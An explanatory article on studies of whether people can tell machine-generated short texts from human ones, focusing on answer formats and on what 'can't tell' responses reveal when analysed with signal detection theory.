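# Human judgement of whether short texts are machine-generated, and what "can't tell" answers reveal

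## What are raters asked, and which answers can they give?

In studies of whether people can detect machine-generated text, a rater reads a short piece of writing, called a fragment, and judges whether a person or a computer program wrote it. Fragments run from a few words to a few hundred. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of thirty studies from 2025 and 2026, lists disinformation, application essays and academic integrity among the worries that motivate this research. Researchers who build text generators have another reason, which depends on how the generators work.

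These programs are language models, which work on tokens (words or parts of words). Given the opening "The ferry was late again, so", a model assigns a probability to every token it knows, perhaps 9% to "we", 6% to "I", and almost nothing to most of the other fifty thousand or so. A rule called the decoding strategy picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. Repeating this a hundred or so times produces a continuation. The simplest strategy draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which occasionally produces an odd word that readers notice. Many developers therefore limit the choice to the most likely tokens. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared limited and unlimited choices using OpenAI's GPT-2. Raters had the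 most trouble identifying text drawn from only the forty most likely tokens at each step, whose overuse of common words made it the easiest for detection software to identify.

Developers train a model on large amounts of human writing, adjusting it until its probabilities come close to what the writers put next. If the match were perfect, nobody could tell its continuations from human ones. So when readers cannot tell the two apart, the model is, in one sense, doing its job well. But readers can also miss differences that exist. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations, using short answers that people and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 had written to questions about stories. A simple statistical model using only features such as length, typing errors and punctuation told GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. Human raters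 did better than guessing but fell well short of that, so they were using only some of the differences.

### Who the raters are and what they know

Many raters are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) hired 780 of them for *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, and paid each $1.25 to judge five texts. The workers had to be in the United States and have a good record on earlier jobs. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes, each at least 100 words long and cut off at the end of a sentence.

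Results depend a good deal on who the raters are. Ippolito's team began with crowd workers, whose accuracy was around 50% even on the longest fragments. More than 70% of their "definitely" votes were for "human", although half of the texts were machine-generated. The team then gave the task to university students, after going through ten examples with them as a group, and the students were right more than 70% of the time on the longest fragments. Other researchers recruit people who know the kind of text being judged. The studies that Ramos reviewed include spine surgeons reading application statements, lecturers reading excerpts in the style of German theses, and just two critics reading poetry. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* assumes that most people have never been rigorously tested on this skill.

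In the usual form of the task, as *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) describes it, a fragment is either entirely human-written or entirely machine-generated apart from an initial prompt that the model had to continue. That paper itself uses a variant in which raters look for the point where a text turns from human to machine. Ippolito and colleagues argue that a long prompt shifts raters from judging how human the text seems to judging how well it follows the prompt, so they gave their model a single token to start from, or none.

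Studies also differ in the share of machine texts and in what raters know about it. Ippolito's team and Clark's both used human and machine texts in equal numbers. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, used a set in which about 98% of the fragments came from machines, and did not tell the raters. Raters in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) knew from the instructions that one of the two online discussions on the screen was by people and the other by an AI. Sometimes raters don't know that there is anything to detect. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put AI agents into small chat teams as ordinary teammates and asked about identity only afterwards. In a small experiment in Ramos's review, with 21 participants, people who knew in advance that their chat partner might be an AI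 were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who did not get this warning.

### Turing's game, and what a fixed text leaves out

The task goes back to Turing (1950), who proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In both versions, the interrogator can give only two answers, that X is the woman or that Y is, and must choose one even with no idea which is right.

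Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the game so well that an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. That allows the interrogator a modest advantage over chance, which is 50 per cent. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* reports that the prediction came true about twenty years late, based on an online game modelled on Turing's. In one such game, "Human or Not", interrogators were right 60 per cent of the time.

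Models have since gone well past Turing's forecast. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute games in which each interrogator talked to a person and a program at once. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to play a humanlike character, for the human 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of those games. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, disagrees that machines have passed, because only one participant mistook the model for a person in a version with no time limit. But Temtsin tested the older GPT-4, and whether a machine can pass in a longer conversation is a fair but different question from Turing's forecast, which was about five minutes.

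A rater reading a fragment has less to go on than Turing's interrogator, who can set traps, follow up an evasive answer and notice how fast the replies come. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, tried to measure this disadvantage by showing 500 transcripts of earlier Turing tests to 109 psychology students, fifty each. The students were right 48.6% of the time and the original interrogators 64.8%. The interrogators had been recruited through social media, so some of that gap may come from differences between the two groups rather than from reading versus talking. The students correctly identified ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 85% of the time, but caught the best GPT-4 player only 22% of the time.

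### One fragment, six ways to answer

Suppose a rater reads this: "The ferry was late again, so we bought chips and counted gulls until the harbour lights came on. My brother said the captain was his uncle, which was a lie, but it passed the time." The line about the uncle seems a little neat, so the rater would put the odds that a machine wrote the text at perhaps 55 to 45. The answer recorded for this rater depends on which answers the form offers.

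| Format | Answers on offer | This rater's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | human; machine | machine |
| Three-way | human; machine; can't tell | can't tell |
| Four strengths | definitely human; possibly human; possibly machine; definitely machine | possibly machine |
| Five strengths | very likely human; more likely human; I don't know; more likely machine; very likely machine | I don't know |
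| Slider | any number from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human) | 45 |
| Two texts | Which of these did a human write? | the other one |

Another rater with the same suspicion might well have ticked "more likely machine" on the five-strength scale, because the form doesn't specify how weak an impression must be to count as not knowing.

The yes/no question, the four strengths and the choice between two texts are all forced choices, meaning they offer no neutral answer. A yes/no answer also doesn't record how sure the rater was, so some researchers collect that separately. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), raters highlight the words that strike them as human or machine-like, choose a label, and then state their confidence in it. The four-strength scale includes confidence in the answer itself. Ippolito's team used this scale, and Clark's team adopted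 it and added a question after each text. Raters who had chosen "definitely human" had to say why, and everyone else had to say what would make the text seem more human. To compute accuracy, Clark and colleagues then merged the four answers into two, so "possibly machine" and "definitely machine" counted the same.

The wording of the neutral answer varies. Yan and colleagues offered "Human", "AI" and "Not sure". In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in chats with AI, the third answer is "I cannot tell whether the partner was human or an AI agent". OpenAI's researchers used the five-strength scale, with "I don't know" in the middle, to test news articles by their model GPT-3 in 2020. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, a study of Japanese texts, uses seven steps from "Extremely AI-like" to "Extremely human-like", and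 the fourth is "Neither AI nor human for certain". Raters in that study also scored their confidence on a separate scale, so someone could be quite confident in a judgement of "neither". The slider, which Loth and colleagues used for news fragments, has no labelled neutral answer, only the region around 50.

A third answer option does not always mean "can't tell". *LLM or Human?* (2026) asked people whether summaries of research were machine-generated, human-written, or human-written with edits by a language model. Choosing the last option is a definite claim about how the text was produced, so it should not be read as indecision. Only about 10% of the answers were "machine-generated", so raters mostly judged that a person had been involved.

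Raters choosing between two texts don't need a settled idea of what human writing looks like, only a sense of which text is closer to it. They may also be influenced by readability. Raters in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tended to credit the more readable text in a pair to the human, even though they found the machine's text easier to read about 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues asked some raters to find the human's answer in a pair and others to find the AI's. Those looking for the AI's answer did better, although identifying one answer also identifies the other. The question can also rest on a false premise. The judges in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) picked the document they thought was human without knowing that both writers had AI to help them.

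### Scoring the answers

Suppose next that one rater gives a yes/no answer to 100 fragments, half of them by a machine.

| | Answer "machine" | Answer "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written fragments | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Human-written fragments | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, here 30 plus 32 out of 100, or 62%. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, here 50%. The hit rate is the share of machine texts the rater calls "machine", 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of human texts the rater calls "machine", 18 out of 50, or 36%.

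The hit rate and the false-alarm rate need to be read together. A rater who answers "machine" every time has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, and has detected nothing. A gap between the two rates shows some ability to tell. In Yan's chat teams the hit rate was 31.7% and the false-alarm rate 27.6%, a gap so small that pure guessing could explain it. Accuracy alone can mislead when the mix of texts is uneven. If 98 of 100 texts are machine-generated, a rater who always answers "machine" scores 98%. The chance level also depends on the number of possible answers. In *LLM or Human?*, which had three kinds of text, it was one in three.

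If the form offers a neutral answer, there is also a can't-tell share, which is the percentage of all answers that are "can't tell", "not sure", "undecided" or "I don't know".

None of these figures shows whether raters agree on individual texts. Researchers measure that agreement, usually correcting for chance. Suppose a second rater judges the same 100 fragments, also answers "machine" 48 times, and matches the first rater on 60 of them. Two raters answering at random in those proportions would match on about 50 (0.48 × 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.50). The statistic kappa divides the agreement beyond chance, 0.10, by the most possible beyond chance, 0.50, which gives 0.20. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and also works with more than two raters.

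Reported agreement between raters ranges from almost none to almost perfect. In a study that Ramos includes, two people who rated application statements for a physical therapy programme reached a kappa of 0.92 and were almost always right. In Ippolito and colleagues' experiment, random pairs of raters gave the same answer on 59% of the fragments, without correction for chance. Clark's crowd workers, who read GPT-3's texts mixed with human ones, had alphas between 0.00 and 0.05, so one worker's answer was almost no help in predicting another's answer about the same text.

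## What does a "can't tell" answer say about the evidence?

A rater with a slight suspicion, like the reader of the ferry passage, may tick "can't tell" or take a side. The choice depends partly on the text and partly on how much doubt the rater will accept. Psychologists separate these two influences with signal detection theory, a model of how people sort uncertain impressions into a few answers. They have applied it to people looking for flaws in factory products, reading dental images and spotting military targets.

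On this theory, a rater who answers "can't tell" has an impression that falls in the middle of a scale, and isn't in any special state of mind. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013), which is about people reporting whether they saw a faint image, explains that impressions vary continuously and that people divide them into categories by applying cut-offs.

### Two curves and two cut-offs

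Suppose each text leaves the rater with an impression x, a number for how machine-like the text seems. Impressions of human texts vary because some people write more stiffly than others, and because the same text may strike a rater differently on another day. In the model, these impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of machine texts follow a curve of the same shape centred at d′ (read "d-prime"). So d′, the rater's sensitivity, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. At d′ = 1, the average machine text seems more machine-like than about 84% of human texts. At d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the impression provides no evidence about whether a machine wrote the text.

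The rater also has two cut-offs, c1 and c2. Below c1 the answer is "human", above c2 it is "machine", and between them it is "can't tell". Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z, the six answer rates are:

| Answer | For a human text | For a machine text |
|---|---|---|
| "human" | Φ(c1) | Φ(c1 − d′) |
| "can't tell" | Φ(c2) − Φ(c1) | Φ(c2 − d′) − Φ(c1 − d′) |
| "machine" | 1 − Φ(c2) | 1 − Φ(c2 − d′) |

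Each column adds up to 1, so only four of the six rates can vary freely, and the model fits those four with three numbers. A study's overall can't-tell share is the average of the middle row, weighted by the proportion of each type of text.

A researcher can calculate d′ and c2 from the answer rates. Let z be the inverse of Φ. The false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(c2), so c2 = −z(false-alarm rate), and the hit rate gives d′ − c2 = z(hit rate). Adding these equations gives d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), the formula that Servajean and Servajean (2026) apply to language models in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. The rater with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 36% has a d′ of 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. Servajean and Servajean also define a measure of lean, minus one half of the sum of the two z-values. It is 0 when the cut-off lies midway between the curves and positive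 when the rater wants extra evidence before answering "machine". Here it is 0.05, so this rater hardly leans.

With two cut-offs, the position of the uncertain band reflects a rater's lean, and its width reflects their caution. If d′ is 1 and the band runs from 0.9 to 1.5, well to the "machine" side of the midpoint at 0.5, the rater says "can't tell" for about 12% of human texts (Φ(1.5) − Φ(0.9) = 0.933 − 0.816) and about 23% of machine texts (Φ(0.5) − Φ(−0.1) = 0.691 − 0.460). Because of this lean toward "human", most of the rater's "can't tell" answers are for machine texts, provided the study uses equal numbers of both.

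A bias toward answering "human" can't explain everything, though. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that such a bias moves the cut-off for all texts alike, so it cannot push d′ below zero. The raters in that study were language models, and some of them did worse than chance on German texts, which means they judged the human texts to be more machine-like than the machine-generated ones.

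### The same loss of ability, seen through two raters

If a rater's uncertain band is always 0.6 wide and centred midway between the curves, it runs from 0.2 to 0.8 at d′ = 1.

- Human texts: Φ(0.8) − Φ(0.2) = 0.788 − 0.579 = 0.209
- Machine texts: Φ(−0.2) − Φ(−0.8) = 0.421 − 0.212 = 0.209

The rater answers "can't tell" about 21% of the time. If the rater loses all ability to tell human from machine text (d′ = 0), the band runs from −0.3 to 0.3, and the can't-tell share is Φ(0.3) − Φ(−0.3) = 0.618 − 0.382 = 0.236, or about 24%. Two studies with 500 answers each could differ by three points through chance alone. The other answers change far more, with the hit rate falling from 58% to 38% and the false-alarm rate rising from 21% to 38%.

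The second rater works out how likely it is that a machine wrote the text and takes a side only when at least 60% sure. That is the sensible policy for someone who gains one point for a right answer, loses one and a half for a wrong one and gets nothing for "can't tell", because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. If half the texts come from machines, the odds that a text with impression x is one of them equal the height of the machine curve at x divided by the height of the human curve. The logarithm of those odds is

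x²/2 − (x − d′)²/2 = d′(x − d′/2).

Being 60% sure means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, whose natural logarithm is 0.405. The rater therefore answers "machine" when x is at least d′/2 + 0.405/d′ and "human" when x is at most d′/2 − 0.405/d′. The "can't tell" band between these values widens as ability falls, because d′ is in the denominator.

| d′ | c1 | c2 | Φ(c2) − Φ(c1) | Can't-tell share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
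| 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.885 − 0.787 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.817 − 0.538 | 28% |
| 0.5 | −0.56 | 1.06 | 0.856 − 0.287 | 57% |
| 0 | none | none | the odds are even for every text | 100% |

(The band sits midway between the curves, so the share is the same for machine texts.)

For this ideal rater, the share of "can't tell" answers is a good gauge of ability only if the 60% rule is known and stays fixed. With the same d′ of 1, a rater who requires only 55% confidence answers "can't tell" 14% of the time, and one who requires 80% does so 78% of the time. Raters who aren't told how much a mistake counts have to decide for themselves. A share of 28% could come from the ideal rater with a d′ of 1 or from someone with no ability whose "can't tell" band runs from −0.36 to 0.36. Because the share depends on both ability and caution, separating the two requires the raters' other answers, for both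 human and machine texts.

People differ in how often they decline to choose under identical conditions, which may reflect differences in caution. Possel, Roelfsema and Self (2025), in *Orientation-tuned surround-suppression is strongest within perceived 3D surfaces*, trained observers to compare the contrast of two striped patches and encouraged them to answer "do not know" when unsure. In the first experiment, individual observers gave that answer on between 2.8% and 24.1% of trials. Some of the spread may come from differences in eyesight, but everyone had the same training and saw the same range of patches.

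### Fitting the model to real answers

The chat-team study by Yan and colleagues provides the counts that the model needs.

| | "Human" | "Not sure" | "AI" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates | 358 | 110 | 217 | 685 |
| Human teammates | 495 | 147 | 245 | 887 |

A d′ of 0.1 with cut-offs at 0.15 and 0.59 reproduces all six rates to within one percentage point. Both cut-offs lie on the "machine" side of the midpoint between the curves, which is 0.05, so these raters leaned toward "human". Their uncertain band was only 0.44 wide. An ideal rater with a d′ of 0.1 would need an impression four standard deviations from the midpoint to be 60% sure, so one who answered "Not sure" below that level would have done so almost every time. The actual raters did so about one time in six. That share understates how weak the evidence was, because a d′ of 0.1 means they had almost nothing to go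 on in the other five judgements in six either.

Studies in which raters compare two texts need a slightly different model. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, assume that raters judge by the difference between their two impressions and are undecided when it falls between two boundaries. Both impressions fluctuate, so the variance of the difference is 2, and the formulas above still apply if every distance is divided by √2. The difference averages +d′ when the machine's text is in one position and −d′ when it is in the other. This gap of 2d′, divided by √2, is 1.41 times the single-text d′, which matters when comparing studies.

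Zhao and colleagues report that raters shown a pair of answers had a d′ of 1.36 when looking for GPT-4's answer and 1.10 when looking for the human's. For GPT-5, the values were 0.77 and 0.27. On the single-text scale, these are roughly 0.96 and 0.78 for GPT-4, and 0.54 and 0.19 for GPT-5. The ideal rater who wants to be 60% sure before choosing would answer "can't tell" about 53% of the time at a d′ of 0.54 and about 97% of the time at 0.19.

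### Four reasons for landing in the middle

The model explains when a rater says "can't tell" but not why the rater's impression fell in the middle. One reason is weak evidence, where nothing in the text strikes the rater as typical of either source. The text may still contain clues. In Yan's chats, a statistical model identified the AI in 95.3% of the teams of two people and one AI, compared with the third expected from guessing. Words like "tell", "know" and "difficult" set apart the comments of "Not sure" raters. These raters seem mostly to have reported that it was difficult to tell, which fits weak evidence, although comments of about twelve words leave little room for detail.

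Evidence can also conflict. In Zhao's GPT-5 material, typing errors were a sign of a human and dense punctuation a sign of the machine, so an answer with plenty of both gives evidence for each. If the errors make a human three times as likely and the punctuation makes a machine three times as likely, the odds return to even, as if the rater had noticed neither. The model keeps only the total, so it gives the same x to a reader with conflicting evidence as to one with weak evidence. But the first needs to know which clue to trust, while the second needs more text or more skill at spotting clues. Zhao's raters often trusted the wrong clue, continuing to use length to identify GPT-5 although it had helped only with GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's. More frequent chatbot users gave proper weight to punctuation and typing errors instead, at least when their task was to find the AI's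 answer.

Some answers reflect a lack of effort. Survey researchers call it "satisficing" when respondents settle for whatever answer gets them past the question, and *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* used its shortest texts to limit this. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, raters had to wait ten seconds before they could answer, and they made 584 of the 1,999 judgements within two seconds after that. Over all judgements, raters picked the document from the control group of writers as the human one 45.87% of the time. Without the hasty judgements the figure was 43.46%, further from the 50% expected by chance, so the hasty judgements had weakened whatever pattern there was.

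That was a forced choice, where careless answers are spread over both options. When a form offers a neutral answer, careless raters may well favor it. If a rater with a d′ of 1 and the 0.6-wide band clicks "can't tell" without reading one time in ten, their share of "can't tell" answers rises from 21% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.209 = 29%. That is about the same share as an ideal rater with the same d′ who thinks carefully about each text.

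When a person and a machine wrote a text together, "can't tell" may be the most accurate answer available, because neither "human" nor "machine" is right. A rater may give that answer even when sure how the text was written. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, let raters report mixed authorship. They took the introductions of thirty journal articles from before ChatGPT's release and prepared five versions of each, from the untouched original to a text that ChatGPT wrote from the title alone. Five specialists chose among five matching labels, three of which meant some mixture.

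The specialists called 12 of 30 purely human texts and 17 of 30 purely machine-written ones mixtures. Someone choosing labels at random would have said "mixture" 18 times in 30 on average, so these counts don't show a preference for the middle. Their overall accuracy of 19%, against a chance level of 20%, also suggests guessing. If mixed texts leave impressions centred midway between the curves, the model predicts that an ideal rater with a d′ of 2 would answer "can't tell" for 16% of them, compared with 10% of the pure ones. The rater would still call most mixed texts "human" or "machine".

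### Telling cautious raters from difficult texts

Forensic scientists face the same ambiguity. In studies of their accuracy, examiners compare pairs of fingerprints or bullets whose true origin the researchers know, and may answer "inconclusive". In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) imagine two versions of a study in which eight examiners judge four items and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. In one version, two examiners call every item inconclusive and the other six never do, so the inconclusive answers are due to the examiners. In the other, all eight call the same single item inconclusive, so the answers are due to the item.

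To measure where a real study lies between these extremes, Luby and Kadane compute the rate of inconclusive answers for each examiner and for each item. They then divide the variance of the examiners' rates by the sum of the two variances. For pairs of fingerprints from the same finger, the result was 6.5%, so nearly all the variation came from differences among the prints. For bullets from the same gun, it was 53%. Some bullet examiners never gave an inconclusive answer, while others gave one more than 90% of the time.

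Temperament does not explain all of that. The FBI does not let its examiners rule out a gun based on individual marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model to examine. The study left out FBI staff, but other laboratories may have the same rule. If they do, their examiners effectively cannot reach the cut-off for "different gun".

Researchers could apply the same calculation to texts whenever several raters read each one. Caution and carelessness would then show up mostly as differences between raters, while weak evidence, conflicting evidence and mixed authorship would show up mostly as differences between texts. However, if all raters are equally cautious, the variance among them is zero and the calculation attributes every "can't tell" to the texts. Each rater also needs to judge a fair number of texts, because a rate based on two or three answers is mostly noise.

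In two forensic studies, the rate of inconclusive answers also depended on whether the samples came from the same source, so an inconclusive answer was a clue to the source. Fingerprint examiners were 2.2 times as likely to reach no conclusion when the prints came from the same finger as when they didn't. Bullet examiners were a third as likely to reach no conclusion when the bullets came from the same gun as when they didn't.

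### Where the model fits poorly

Assuming that both curves are equally wide is convenient but often wrong. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?* describes memory experiments in which people say whether they have seen an item before. The results regularly show a lopsided pattern that equally wide curves can't produce, and the paper's example has a standard deviation of 1.3 for old items and 1 for new ones. Suppose machine texts had the wider curve, with a standard deviation of 1.3, a d′ of 1 and the band from 0.2 to 0.8. The share would stay at 21% for human texts but drop to 17% for machine texts, because a wider curve has less of its area in the middle. A researcher who assumed equal curves would attribute this gap to lean.

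A "can't tell" option makes it possible to check whether the two curves have equal spreads, because it gives two cut-offs where a yes/no study has only one. Each cut-off has a z-value on each curve, and if the spreads are equal, the distance between the two z-values should be the same on both curves. In a visual detection task in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of confidence in visual judgements, the median ratio of these distances was 0.86, which implies that the signal curve was about 16% wider. In Yan's data the cut-offs are 0.448 apart on the human curve and 0.420 apart on the machine curve, a ratio of 0.94. With so few answers, that is too close to 1 to count as a difference.

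Raters also move their cut-offs, sometimes at random. *Bootstrap Markov chain Monte Carlo and optimal solutions* (2010) treats the familiar model as a special case of a more general one in which the cut-offs vary from one judgement to the next. This variation has the same effect as extra noise in the rater's impression. If the cut-offs vary with a standard deviation of 0.75, a true d′ of 1 appears as 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8, and the researcher underestimates how well the rater can tell the texts apart.

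Raters move their cut-offs deliberately in some cases, but people tend to move them too little. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best cut-off from d′, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and how common the signal is. If the share of machine texts fell from half to a fifth, the ideal rater above should raise both cut-offs by ln(4)/d′, or 1.39 at a d′ of 1. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews decades of experiments in which people adjusted their cut-offs too little, a habit called "sluggish beta". So even raters who know the true mix of texts will probably not use "can't tell" as the ideal rater would.

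Attention may matter too. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* describes an experiment in which observers were readier to report a stimulus when they weren't attending to it, although their sensitivity (d′) was the same. Critics have since disputed the original explanation, that people apply one fixed cut-off to everything. If something similar happens in reading, the same rater could give different answers to a skimmed text and a carefully read one, even when both reads are equally informative.

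Researchers also disagree about whether the uncertain band exists before a form asks about it. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* asked observers which way a pattern was tilted, with no third answer. It compared a model with one cut-off to a model in which observers are undecided, and guess, when their impression falls between two boundaries. The single cut-off fitted better in 18 of the 19 data sets. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana find it odd to suppose that people can notice two things seeming equal only when a form offers that answer, and they point out that experimenters routinely tell observers to guess in such cases.

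## How often do raters answer "can't tell"?

When a form offers a neutral answer, raters choose it in roughly 3% to 16% of their judgements, even when their other answers are little better than guesses. Few studies report this figure because many short-text studies leave the option out. *When Detection Fails* (2025) asked participants to label tweets either "human-written" or "AI-generated". Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgements on a slider that also had no neutral answer.

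### News articles from weak and strong models

The longest series of rates for "can't tell" answers comes from OpenAI's 2020 test of news articles by GPT-3. The researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the website newser.com and had eight models of different sizes, up to the full GPT-3, write matching articles of about 200 words each. Around 80 people in the United States took a quiz for each model. Each quiz had 25 articles, about half of them machine-written, and used the five-point scale with "I don't know" in the middle. To check that people were making an effort, the researchers gave another group articles from a deliberately bad model, which wrote without seeing the titles and picked its tokens more randomly.

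In the table, accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "can't tell" answers. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Accuracy | "I don't know" | Ideal rater who must be 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% | 3.6% | 8% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 350 million | 61% | 6.0% | 51% |
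| 760 million | 68% | 8.7% | 30% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 7.5% | 47% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 7.1% | 47% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 6.2% | 56% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 7.1% | 89% |
| 175 billion (full GPT-3) | 52% | 7.8% | nearly 100% |

Between the bad model and the full GPT-3, accuracy fell almost to chance, but the share of "I don't know" answers only doubled. The share was highest, at 8.7%, for a model in the middle of the range, but that peak may not mean much, because each share is based on 1,400 to 2,000 answers and a one-point gap could easily be luck. With the full GPT-3, participants chose human or machine 92% of the time and were right in 52% of those cases.

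The last column shows how often the ideal rater from the two-cut-off model would answer "can't tell" with the same ability. A rater who has to choose, and doesn't lean towards either answer, is right with probability Φ(d′/2), so an accuracy of 76% implies a d′ of 2 × 0.706 = 1.41. The uncertain band then extends 0.405/1.41 = 0.29 on either side of the midpoint, 0.71, so the cut-offs are 0.42 and 0.99. The share of "can't tell" answers is Φ(0.99) − Φ(0.42) = 0.839 − 0.663, or about 18%.

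This comparison is rough, mainly because the two accuracies measure different things. OpenAI's figure leaves out the "I don't know" answers, whereas Φ(d′/2) is the accuracy of someone who answers every time. An ideal rater who skips the doubtful texts is more accurate on the rest, and so needs less ability to reach the same score. If the ideal rater's accuracy also leaves out "I don't know" answers, the expected shares of those answers rise to 11%, 25% and 94% at accuracies of 86%, 76% and 62%. Accuracies of 55% and 52% become impossible, because a rater who answers only when at least 60% sure, and who judges that correctly, is right at least 60% of the time. The mismatch therefore makes the participants look more like the ideal rater than they were.

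The 60% rule is also arbitrary. Participants received $12 regardless of whether their answers were right, so they had no particular reason to avoid guessing. But no single threshold fits the whole table. To match the actual shares of "can't tell" answers, an ideal rater would need to be 54% sure before choosing with the bad model, but only 50.2% sure with the full GPT-3.

A band of fixed width fits much better. Calculated from each row's accuracy and can't-tell share, the uncertain band is between 0.16 and 0.24 standard deviations wide for all nine models. So the participants resemble the rater in the earlier example whose can't-tell share hardly changes when they lose all ability to tell the texts apart. To say "I don't know" more often about GPT-3's articles, they would have had to realise that their impressions were no longer reliable, which seems hard to learn from reading alone. They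 did seem to notice that the task was harder, because they spent more time per article as the models got larger.

Accuracy on individual articles suggests that readers' impressions stayed strong. The GPT-3 article that people found hardest to spot, about a split in the United Methodist Church, had an accuracy of 12%, meaning that about seven in eight of the people who took a side thought a human had written it. The easiest, about Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, had 61%. If readers had no impression either way of the Methodist article, their guesses should have divided about evenly. An average near 50% can hide a good deal of this kind of shared error.

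The researchers also ran a smaller test with articles of about 500 words, based on twelve Reuters stories. Participants answered "I don't know" 2.7% of the time for the bad model and 10.6% for the full GPT-3, the widest gap in the experiment but still far from the ideal rater's. Their accuracies were 88% and 52%. These participants also answered comprehension questions and read the articles in three stages, thirty seconds apart, so more careful reading may account for some of the extra doubt.

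People still struggle to recognise text from models newer than GPT-3. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of the human ones.

### Human and machine texts counted separately

OpenAI published a single "I don't know" share for each model, so its tables don't show whether raters were unsure more often about the human articles or the machine ones. Three later studies allow that comparison.

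In the most recent study, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b rewrite six real, short LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each model rewrote each post under four instructions, such as "Refine this post." Each of 214 participants read one unaltered post and three altered ones. They first rated the posts' trustworthiness without being told about AI, then saw the posts again and rated how far they agreed that a human had written each one entirely, without AI tools. The midpoint of this five-point scale was "Don't know / can't say". Because the statement includes the word "entirely", readers who suspect a mix of human and machine writing should disagree rather than choose the midpoint.

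In Yan and colleagues' study of chat teams, raters judged conversations rather than fragments. They had spent ten minutes solving a problem with each teammate by text message and could have asked questions.

For the third data set, in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted 200 texts, half human and half from ChatGPT, into "human", "machine" and "undecided". The human texts came from question-and-answer sites, Wikipedia, scientific papers and Twitter. Three people settled on one final label for each text together, so the percentages for this study are shares of texts, while those for the other studies are shares of individual answers.

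| Source of the text | Number | "Human" | Uncertain | "Machine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joos and colleagues: untouched posts | 214 | 67.3% | 10.3% | 22.4% |
| Joos and colleagues: AI-altered posts | 642 | 42.8% | 14.2% | 43.0% |
| Yan and colleagues: human teammates | 887 | 55.8% | 16.6% | 27.6% |
| Yan and colleagues: AI teammates | 685 | 52.3% | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Ji and colleagues: human texts | 100 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
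| Ji and colleagues: machine texts | 100 | 0% | 79% | 21% |

Overall, the uncertain answer took 13.2% of the judgements of LinkedIn posts, 16.4% of the judgements of teammates and 47% of Ji's texts.

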